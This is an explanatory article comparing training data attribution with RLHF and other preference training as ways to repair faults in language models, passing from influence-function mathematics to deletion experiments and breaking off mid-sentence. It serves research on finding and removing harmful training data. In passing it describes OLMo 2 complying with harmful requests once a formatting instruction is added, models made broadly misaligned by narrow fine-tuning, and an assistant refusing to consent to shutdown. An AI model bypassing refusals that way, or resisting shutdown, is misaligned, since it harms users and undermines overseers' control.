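# Repairing Language Model Behaviour: Training Data Attribution Compared with RLHF and Other Preference Training

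## The question and the two repair methods

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of its behaviour comes from the examples its developers trained it on. Sometimes the finished model has a fault, meaning a behaviour that people want it to stop, such as giving dangerous advice or flattering the user. Developers can try to repair a fault through training in two broad ways. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to the fault, so that someone can remove or change the examples behind it. Preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model on new judgements of which responses people prefer.

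### One fault, two repairs

OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that OLMo 2 complies with some harmful requests when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction. One of their prompts asks for something harmful to say when yelling at one's parents, in no more than 50 words. Without the word limit, the model refuses. With a formatting instruction, it complies roughly 7% of the time. The instruction can be unrelated to the request, such as "respond in formal English". Ordinary safety tests miss this fault because they use harmful requests without added formatting instructions.

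The cause lay in the model's preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one as preferred. OLMo 2's developers built 378,341 of these automatically. They sampled responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, kept the top-scoring response as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. In some pairs, the prompt was harmful, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, so training on them pushed the model towards compliance. This is a natural fault rather than an injected one, meaning that researchers did not create it by adding bad data on purpose.

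To repair the fault by attribution, Xiao and Aranguri first collected a query set, meaning the examples of the fault that an attribution method takes as input. It contained 150 prompts that set off the fault, each with a harmful response from the faulty model and a harmless one from the version before preference training. They then scored every preference pair by how closely the change in the model's internal activations from its rejected to its preferred response resembled the change from the harmless to the harmful responses. They either deleted the highest-scoring pairs, up to 30,000 of them, or swapped their labels so that the refusal became the preferred response. Finally, they repeated preference training from the same starting point on the changed data and counted harmful responses to 120 other prompts.

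Their experiments compared ways of ranking the old data but did not include a repair by new preferences, so the repair described here follows usual practice. A team would write prompts that join a harmful request to a formatting instruction and have the current model answer each one several times. People working from written guidelines would mark the better response. The team would then train the model on these comparisons, either by RLHF, which first fits a reward model (a model that scores responses) to them, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. Training can start from the faulty model, and the team does not need to find out why it complied with the harmful requests.

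### The stages of training, and where a fault can enter

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint, or saved model, that the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing. In it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, largely from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter runs on selected material, one for skills such as mathematics and code and one for long documents. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the name, then continued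 with senators, executive orders and calendar trivia.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training comes after that. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one given response, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Some recent recipes, including Olmo 3's, add a stage that rewards correct answers where a program can check them, as in mathematics.

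A fault can enter at any of these stages, though the evidence is clearer for some than for others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that common pretraining datasets contain toxic and even illegal material, and that researchers have found such data sometimes improves and sometimes harms the safety of the final system. In a controlled test for *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. On one set of questions about how an AI assistant should act, the model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained with most text about AI filtered out. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate much further, and much of that advantage remained after identical SFT and DPO.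 However, a model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also had a lower rate than the ordinary model after the same later training. The questions were multiple-choice, and answering them is quite different from refusing a real request.

At the SFT stage, a model can pick up faults along with the skills that developers want. When *Concept Influence* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen2-7B model on the English part of OASST1, a public post-training dataset, the model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its score for an "evil" trait rose from about 0.5 to about 2.3. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) study datasets in which no single example looks harmful, yet training on the whole set weakens the model's safety. Filters that look for harmful content in individual examples struggle with such data. The same paper also studies emergent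 misalignment, where fine-tuning on something as narrow as insecure code leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Preference training can introduce a fault through bad labels, as in OLMo 2. Human labels can cause this too. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) discusses labellers who favour the longer or more flattering response, whatever its quality. A reward model fitted to their choices can learn the same bias.

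Knowing which training stage introduced a fault matters much more for attribution than for preference collection, because attribution has to search the right data. A developer can narrow the search by comparing checkpoints. OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint almost never complied with the harmful requests, with or without the formatting instruction, but the checkpoint after DPO did, which pointed to the preference pairs. This inference can be wrong, since an earlier stage may have contributed to a behaviour that only appears later. The comparison is still useful because attribution produces a ranking even when it searches the wrong data, and the top-ranked examples may then have nothing to do with the fault.

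### What attribution asks

Attribution rests on a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if certain examples had been absent from its training, or had counted for more or less? The direct way to answer it is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare its behaviour. Testing each of OLMo 2's preference pairs this way would take 378,341 separate runs of preference training. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes such retraining as typically infeasible, so researchers use estimates instead. The classical estimate, the influence score, is the predicted change in a behaviour if the weight of one training example changes slightly. It is calculated from the trained model without retraining.

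*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question has no single answer until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the example, and the training process that turns that change into a different model. Whether a model refuses or complies is an either-or outcome, which most methods can't handle mathematically. They substitute a smoother measure, such as the probability of one particular harmful response, and this may point to different examples. Removing an example and reweighting it are also different interventions, and the paper shows in a small controlled setting that the two can rank examples differently even when the calculation is exact. The training process matters too, because making one small extra update to the finished model is very different from repeating a whole training stage.

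The question is also ambiguous about which model it concerns. Large-scale training involves randomness, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that earlier methods predict how a training procedure would behave on average with different data, and aims instead to predict how one specific model would have behaved. Someone investigating why a released model complied wants a prediction for that model, while a developer about to retrain with fresh randomness probably wants the average.

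An attribution score is therefore a prediction, and retraining on the changed data tests it. Xiao and Aranguri's score measures resemblance and doesn't simulate removing an example, so their case for cause and effect depends on the retraining. Retraining tests the deleted pairs only as a group. If the fault shrinks after 30,000 pairs are deleted, some of them contributed to it, but many others may have been harmless.

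### What new preferences add

A new preference label adds information about what someone wants, which the original training set may not contain. Attribution adds very little information of this kind. Human judgement enters mainly through the query set, when somebody decides which outputs are faults. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attribution-based repair, LANCET, and describes it as needing no human involvement. That seems fair for the correction itself, but the paper's problem statement starts from a collection of undesirable outputs, which someone or something had to judge undesirable.

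This difference limits what each method can do. Deleting examples moves a model towards what it would have been without them, which helps if that model was better. This was the case with OLMo 2, which refused before preference training and so had good behaviour to return to. Deletion can't supply a response that nothing in the data demonstrates. Zhang and colleagues' motivating case falls between these two. They argue that norms change over time, and that data that once looked acceptable can leave a model with outdated attitudes. Attribution can find the old data, but the developer still needs a source for current attitudes. Zhang and colleagues also question whether the other method's newly collected data really overrides the influence of the old.

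Labels or corrections can come from a language model instead of a person, a practice known as AI feedback. GPT-4o's grades for OLMo 2 are an example. An experiment that compares attribution with AI feedback shows only how attribution compares with new judgements from a model. We can only infer whether the result would hold for new human preferences.

### What each method needs

Attribution needs the original training data for the relevant stage and examples of the fault. If the repair involves retraining, it also needs the checkpoint from which that stage began and the means to run the stage again. A model's developer should have all of this. Outsiders usually don't, because most openly available models come as final weights without the data. Xiao and Aranguri say they used OLMo 2 because it belonged to the only recent, competitive open model family that released post-training data and intermediate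 checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues, who released the data and checkpoints for every stage of Olmo 3, also count Marin and Apertus as fully open.

Preference collection needs a model that the team can train, a supply of prompts, and judges. The team can do without the old data or a theory of the cause, but it needs some idea of when the fault appears. If a team had collected comparisons on plain harmful requests to OLMo 2, the model would have refused nearly every time, and the annotators would mostly have been choosing between two refusals. Getting judgments also takes considerable work. Lambert describes finding a vendor, agreeing on detailed instructions, and receiving the data in weekly batches, with more of the data discarded from early batches than from later ones.

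The two methods can be combined, because preference pairs are training data and attribution can be applied to them. Swapping labels in OLMo 2's pairs was one example. Min and colleagues apply attribution to the reward model in RLHF. They assemble a small set of trusted comparisons, such as ones where the preferred response is both helpful and short, and look for training labels that make the reward model worse at predicting those comparisons. A developer could therefore collect new preferences and use attribution to clean them before training. LANCET combines the methods differently, using influence scores where preference training would normally use people's choices.

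### What "better" could mean

There are several ways to judge which repair is better, and a method can do well by one and badly by another. The most obvious is to measure how much less often the fault appears after the repair. This is a poor guide on its own, because a model that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one but would be useless.

So side effects have to count separately. For a fault like OLMo 2's, the most likely one is over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A repair can also damage unrelated skills. Xiao and Aranguri tested for both, with benchmarks for exaggerated refusal, mathematics and instruction-following. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which deletes, upweights or rewrites influential SFT examples, also measures side effects alongside the intended change, and warns that such techniques could cause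 excessive refusals.

The resources needed for the two methods are hard to compare because they differ in kind. Attribution requires computing power to score the data and often to repeat a training stage. Collecting preferences takes money and weeks of people's work, and the training that follows also requires computing power. Which method takes fewer resources depends partly on what a developer already has. Outsiders without access to the training data can't use attribution.

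Then there is reach, by which I mean nothing more than whether the repair works on prompts unlike the ones used to make it.

Both the examples in a query set and the prompts that annotators see are limited in number. OLMo 2's fault could reappear when a prompt contains a kind of request or an added instruction that neither covered, so a fair test has to include prompts that were not used in the repair.

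Whether a repair lasts is also a separate question, because customers often fine-tune models on their own data and developers keep training them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reviews research in which even limited harmful fine-tuning substantially weakened a model's safety training. A repaired OLMo 2 might refuse every test prompt at release, then comply again after a customer first fine-tunes it.

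## Finding the training examples behind a fault

Attribution turns a query set into a ranked list of training examples. The developer's choices during this process affect which examples rank highest.

### Writing the query set

The obvious query set is a sample of the model's bad outputs and the prompts that produced them. This works poorly when the outputs are long, because most words in a harmful answer are harmless. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that the few unsafe words then contribute too little to the score, and the ranking becomes noisy.

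Their method, DABUF, deals with this by changing the query set to suit the fault. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, a classifier first screens the training data for harmful text. People then check the flagged examples, fewer than 200 in each experiment, and the confirmed ones replace the model's outputs as the query set. For gender bias in guessing a person's occupation, the model's answers are short, and Pan and colleagues use them directly.

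Another remedy is to pair each bad output with a good one. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models and queried them with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's removes most of what the two have in common. For reflexive pronouns, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the method needed this contrast to find the right training sentences. For two other constructions and for facts, querying with the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well. The study did not involve repairing a fault, but its result supports Xiao and Aranguri's decision to pair each harmful OLMo 2 response with a harmless one.

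### From a behaviour to an influence score

The next step is to choose a smooth measure, usually written φ, as a proxy for the behaviour. Most methods use the loss on the query response, which is low when the model assigns that response a high probability.

The influence function comes from asking how φ would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L over n examples. Suppose example z receives a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient (the vector of slopes of the loss) must again be zero:

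(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule converts the movement of the parameters into a change in behaviour:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

If φ is the loss on a harmful response, a negative score means that giving z more weight makes the response more likely.

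The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. One example can move the parameters much further in a flat direction than in a steeply curved one, where even a small step would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this difference.

### Why a small reweighting differs from a deletion

An example is a model whose one parameter is the number it always predicts. Its training data are 1, 2 and 9, and its loss on each is half the squared error, so it learns to predict the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, so dθ/dε is 5. Deleting the 9 means setting ε to −1/3. The influence function predicts a change of 5 × (−1/3), or about −1.67, which would lower the prediction to about 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 would actually lower it to their mean, 1.5.

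| Weight left on the 9 | True prediction | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 0% | 1.50 | 2.33 |

The estimate is good for a small reweighting and poor for a deletion because it uses the curvature of the original data. Deleting the 9 also removes a third of the curvature, so the prediction moves further than estimated. Dividing the estimate of −1.67 by the remaining two-thirds gives the correct change of −2.5.

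In this example, the estimate is too small by the same factor for every number, so the ranking is still right. The error also shrinks as the dataset grows. If every example contributed equal curvature, the estimate for deleting one of OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs would be almost exact, while deleting 30,000 would have an effect about 9% larger than predicted. In language models, curvature varies between examples and changes as the parameters move, so errors can alter the ranking as well as the size of the scores. Adding up individual scores to predict the effect of a group also ignores interactions between its members.

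### What EK-FAC approximates

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it, starting from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is similar to the Hessian but has no negative curvature for the usual training loss. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then makes another pass over training data to correct the amount of curvature in each direction. Researchers also add a small constant, known as damping, so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores. LANCET uses a different approximation, LinFAC.

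Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative method, and much faster. One of their queries was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

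These results have limits that matter for repair. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they included only some of each model's parameters in their calculations. The refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence on pretrained models, so the scores could not measure fine-tuning's contribution.

### Cheaper scores

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. An example gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the harmful response more likely. TracIn makes this comparison at several checkpoints saved during training and adds up the results. LESS, designed for choosing instruction-tuning data, uses gradients from a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), compresses them, and adjusts for the way the optimiser rescales each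 update. DABUF also scores examples by comparing gradients directly, with each gradient compressed to 8,192 numbers.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the differences in loss, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Averaged over four datasets, TracIn scored 11.3 and LESS scored 16.2. LoGra, which keeps an approximate Hessian but compresses the gradients, scored 18.5. Their own method, AirRep, scored 26.2 by learning from the results of 10,000 earlier fine-tuning runs. Randomness in training keeps any method below 100, but these are still weak predictions.

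Unlike attribution methods, classifiers and LLM judges score what an example says. They can flag a harmful training example without any evidence that it affected the model, and miss a harmless-looking one that did. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches by hiding 97 unsafe examples from the ToxicChat dataset among more than 41,000 ordinary ones, then repeating the test with 65 from XSTest-Response. A method scored higher if it found more of the unsafe examples with fewer false alarms. With Llama-3-8B, the attribution method DABUF beat the best classifier, Wildguard, by 52.0 to 44.5 on ToxicChat, but lost by 74.1 to 85.9 on XSTest-Response.

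They then deleted each method's top 100 examples and retrained the model. In the XSTest-Response experiment, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 10 of 20 test prompts before any deletion, 3 after deletion by Wildguard's ranking, and 1 after deletion by DABUF's, even though DABUF had found slightly fewer of the hidden examples. This is consistent with some unsafe examples mattering more than others, but a difference of two prompts is weak evidence. On ToxicChat, the model still gave unsafe responses to 26 of 30 prompts after DABUF's deletions and 27 after Wildguard's. DABUF also had an advantage in detection because its query set consisted of unsafe examples already confirmed in the training data.

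The gender-bias test shows more clearly where attribution could be useful, because ordinary safety classifiers don't screen for gender bias. Pan and colleagues added 150 biased biographies to 10,000 others. In Llama-3-8B, this widened the gap between how often the model correctly identified male and female physicians from 0.04 to 0.16. DABUF detected the biased biographies well, but deleting the 100 examples it ranked highest reduced the gap only to 0.14. In Gemma-2-9B, the deletion reduced the gap from 0.08 to 0.02, the same as with unbiased data.

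### Replacing the test example with a concept

An influence score for one harmful response may pick out training data that shares its incidental subject matter. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues try to avoid this by changing φ. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction among these activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil" or flattery. Kowal and colleagues replace the loss on a test response with the strength of the activation along that direction:

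φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here v is the concept direction and a(x, θ) is the activation when the model processes test input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same, including the inverse Hessian, which they approximate with EK-FAC. The method still needs test inputs, so they use the fine-tuned model's responses that scored highest for the trait. Using the top five responses instead of only the top one made little difference.

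They also derive two scores that need much less compute. Both ignore the Hessian and how a parameter change caused by one text alters the activations on another, which leaves roughly a projection on the concept direction. "Projection difference" measures how much further a training response lies along that direction than the response the model would have given on its own. "Vector filter" uses only the training response. The scoring vector in the OLMo 2 study belongs to the same family. These scores need no gradients, but they rest on strong simplifications, so their value depends on how well they perform in tests.

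In their main experiment, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were good and half were bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by four methods and retrained on parts of each ranking. An LLM judge then scored the resulting models for "evil" from 0 to 100.

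Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the trait score, and training on them alone raised it. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset chosen by influence produced about 10. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The projection methods also did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable on mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. Results for flattery and for Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar, though projection difference was sometimes the best method.

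The time to score 1,000 examples varied greatly:

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. Concept Influence improves the ranking but saves no time.

The vector filter, which needs the least compute, worked best on OASST1, the public dataset whose harmful side effects were described earlier. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as fine-tuning on the whole dataset, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. This is encouraging because nobody had planted the bad examples. However, the method discards 95% of the data, which is a more drastic change than removing a few harmful examples.

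### Inspecting the top of the ranking

Reading the highest-ranked examples can reveal when an attribution method has obviously failed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the training data behind a model's instructions for insider trading. The top-ranked example was about recycling paper for one influence method and was an explanation of linear regression for two others. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts, found instructions for identity theft.

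Strange results need a closer look before anyone dismisses them. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top-ranked sentences in their grammar tests, many lacked the construction they were looking for but contained something related. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Other strange results came from the method itself. In the tests on facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". The researchers attribute these to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

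A plausible list of examples can also mislead, because readers tend to find the cause they expect. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped examples by subject automatically. For a response about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions favoured groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favoured groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. The Concept Influence groups look more plausible, and they also had the larger effect when Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups and retrained.

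### Doubts about influence scores

The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum, which training has reached. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how far influence estimates differ from the results of retraining without an example, and investigated why.

Most of the difference between the influence estimates and retraining came from three causes other than arithmetic. Influence functions describe a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas retraining starts again and may end with quite different parameters. Damping also keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones. Real training stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change after further training comes from training for longer. The straight-line approximation, which caused all of the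 error in the example with 1, 2 and 9, mattered much less in most networks when single examples were removed.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good at estimating how a finished model would change if it adjusted to the removal of an example while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. They argue that this is still useful for finding mislabelled data. But a developer who deletes examples and repeats a training stage needs to know how the retrained model will behave, which influence functions predict poorly.

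Li and colleagues provide more damaging evidence from a test that resembles repairing a real fault. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether influence methods could identify the harmful ones. For Llama, the methods' top choice was correct at least 92.5% of the time when half the data was harmful, but at most 7.3% of the time when only 8% was. Comparing internal representations still gave a correct top choice in about 98% of cases. But that method's top 20 contained only about half of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral, so deleting its top 20 would have left many harmful examples in the data.

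This result also limits what we can conclude from the four datasets in *Concept Influence* in which half the examples are bad. Li and colleagues found influence methods most accurate at that proportion, and most natural faults probably involve a far smaller share of bad data.

Li and colleagues tested LiSSA, a faster method called DataInf, and gradients without a Hessian, but not EK-FAC. They argue that damping can overwhelm the Hessian in large models, so that elaborate methods behave like plain gradient similarity. In pretraining, however, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, beat gradient similarity on all four kinds of grammar tested. But Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC only about as accurate as LiSSA, so a better approximation of the Hessian may not have made the influence methods succeed in Li and colleagues' test.

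Using gradients without a Hessian, DABUF found about half of the ToxicChat examples within its top 100, though they made up only about 0.2% of the data. The query set may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' results, since DABUF searched with confirmed harmful training examples and Li and colleagues with model responses. Nobody has tested that explanation by changing only the query set.

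Li and colleagues also object that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made the model stop refusing harmful requests. This objection is weaker, because the influence formula depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

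Sindlinger and colleagues provide the most careful check of whether the scores find relevant data. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a given construction or fact, and kept only the queries that the model got right with those sentences and wrong without them. In their largest models, up to 86% of the top 10 sentences contained the target when it was a phrase such as "there are few", but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive pronoun. For facts, the best figure was 35% or 26%, depending on the training data. Keyword search found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some published benchmarks and loses to them on others. A developer would benefit from running a keyword search and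 a representation-based score alongside any influence method.

### Scale

At the speeds measured in *Concept Influence*, scoring as many examples as OLMo 2 has preference pairs would take about five days with influence functions and six hours with the vector filter. Scoring the actual pairs would take longer because each has two responses. Searching post-training data is therefore feasible, but searching pretraining data is much harder because it contains trillions of tokens.

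In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use attribution in pretraining to discover general properties of useful or harmful data, which a filter that needs less compute could then look for. This is a position paper with no new experiments, so it doesn't establish that attribution works at that scale. Its main example is IF-Guide, a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs in a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Scoring individual tokens and discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of them cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Scores from the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters trained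 on the same data, which suggests that developers could run the compute-heavy search on a small model. Matlin and colleagues point out, however, that nobody has shown that the approach beats a low-compute toxicity classifier once the compute for attribution is counted.

Software is making larger searches easier. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a library that ran attribution on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without changes to the training code. The direct check of accuracy was much smaller and compared attribution scores with the results of retraining for 50 training sequences.

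## Deleting, reweighting and rewriting training data

Once developers have a ranked list of SFT examples, they can delete the top ones, change their weight in training, or rewrite their responses. SFT data are an obvious place to try this. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this claim to other model families.

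### What each change does to training

SFT adjusts the parameters θ to lower a weighted sum of losses:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its response, and the weight wᵢ is normally 1. Deletion sets the weight to 0. Reweighting sets it to some other value, and a weight of 2 has roughly the same effect as including the example twice. Neither changes the response.

Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces yᵢ with a new response, ỹᵢ. The example's gradient then changes by

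∇ℓ(xᵢ, ỹᵢ, θ) − ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ)

Rewriting a training example subtracts its old gradient and adds a new one. This has the same effect as deleting the example and adding a new one to the dataset, which provides new supervision.

A toy case shows the difference between deleting and rewriting examples. Suppose a model is asked only one kind of question and learns to give each answer as often as it appears in the training data. If 50 of its 100 training examples contain a bad answer, deleting 20 of those leaves 30 bad answers among 80 examples, and the model's rate of bad answers falls from 50% to 37.5%. Rewriting the same 20 with good answers lowers it to 30%. If all 100 examples contain the bad answer, deleting 20 has no effect because the other 80 also contain it, but rewriting 20 lowers the rate from 100% to 80%.

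Real models generalise from one prompt to another, so these numbers won't apply to them. But the toy case shows how deletion can fail, even with a perfect ranking, when many examples teach the same fault.

Deletion seems best suited to examples that teach little besides the fault, as long as the model can learn good behaviour from the rest of the data or already has it from an earlier stage. It doesn't require anyone to decide what the right response would have been. If the examples also teach a useful skill, lowering their weight keeps some of that benefit. Raising the weight makes sense for examples of a wanted behaviour that the data rarely show. Rewriting suits prompts that users are likely to send, because deleting those examples would leave the model to rely on what it learned elsewhere, but a person or another model has to supply the new responses.

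### Unequal effects of bad examples

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on a fault they had introduced deliberately. They fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced emergent misalignment. They tested for this with 44 questions on other subjects, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. An LLM judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned before this fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned after it.

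The researchers then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC. Their query set contained both good and bad answers from the misaligned model. They weighted each answer by how far its rating lay from the average for the same question, so that features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a safety classifier. WildGuard classed all of the bad advice as harmful, but its confidence varied, so they ranked the examples by confidence.

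For each way of choosing what to delete, they retrained the model 12 times with different random starting weights and data orders. The approximate results for career advice were:

| 20% of examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
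| Least harmful, by WildGuard | 47% |

Random deletion matched the toy case in which every example is bad, but the two EK-FAC deletions did not, so the examples can't all have had the same effect. Deleting the least influential examples made the model worse, even though they were also bad advice.

This is probably because mild examples diluted the extreme ones. In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a customer service worker was to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years' experience asked for an advanced course and was recommended a free one for beginners. That is poor advice, but a well-meaning assistant might give it.

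Even the best of these deletions was a weak repair, since the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The data were also so redundant that training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. When the researchers chose the 5% by score, the misalignment rate was as high as 60% for one selection and only 20% for another. A single pass through 1% of the data had little effect, but repeating the most influential 1% until the model had received as many updates as in the full run produced most of the misalignment. A developer would have had to delete nearly the whole dataset to remove the misalignment.

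Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each group alone. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Misalignment in the groups in between mostly followed the ranking. Part of this difference arises because some examples teach bad career advice more strongly than others. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

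One weakness is that the researchers drew the query set from their test questions. As a check, they built the query set from half of those questions and tested on all of them, and the results barely changed.

The researchers had less success explaining what makes an example influential. Length and training loss barely predicted influence. Influence scores correlated moderately with an LLM judge's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. This is a problem for the proposal by Matlin and colleagues, described earlier, to use attribution to find general properties of harmful data that a simpler filter could then look for.

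### Finding bad examples and repairing the model

All of the advice in those experiments was bad, so the experiments couldn't show how well WildGuard separates bad advice from good. Paulo and colleagues therefore also trained on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. WildGuard's AUC was 0.9998 and EK-FAC's was 0.9171. Yet deleting the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining left the model slightly less misaligned than doing the same with WildGuard.

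The amount of bad data left over can't explain this result. Everything WildGuard deleted was bad advice, which left 37.5% of the remaining examples bad. About 96% of EK-FAC's deletions were bad, which left about 38.5%. EK-FAC deleted fewer bad examples, but the ones it deleted seem to have affected the model more. AUC doesn't measure this difference, because it counts every bad example equally. EK-FAC's advantage was small, though, and WildGuard needed only a fraction of the computation.

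Another test found a much larger gap between detection and repair, but was far less favourable to EK-FAC. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They deleted the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and measured emergent misalignment after retraining:

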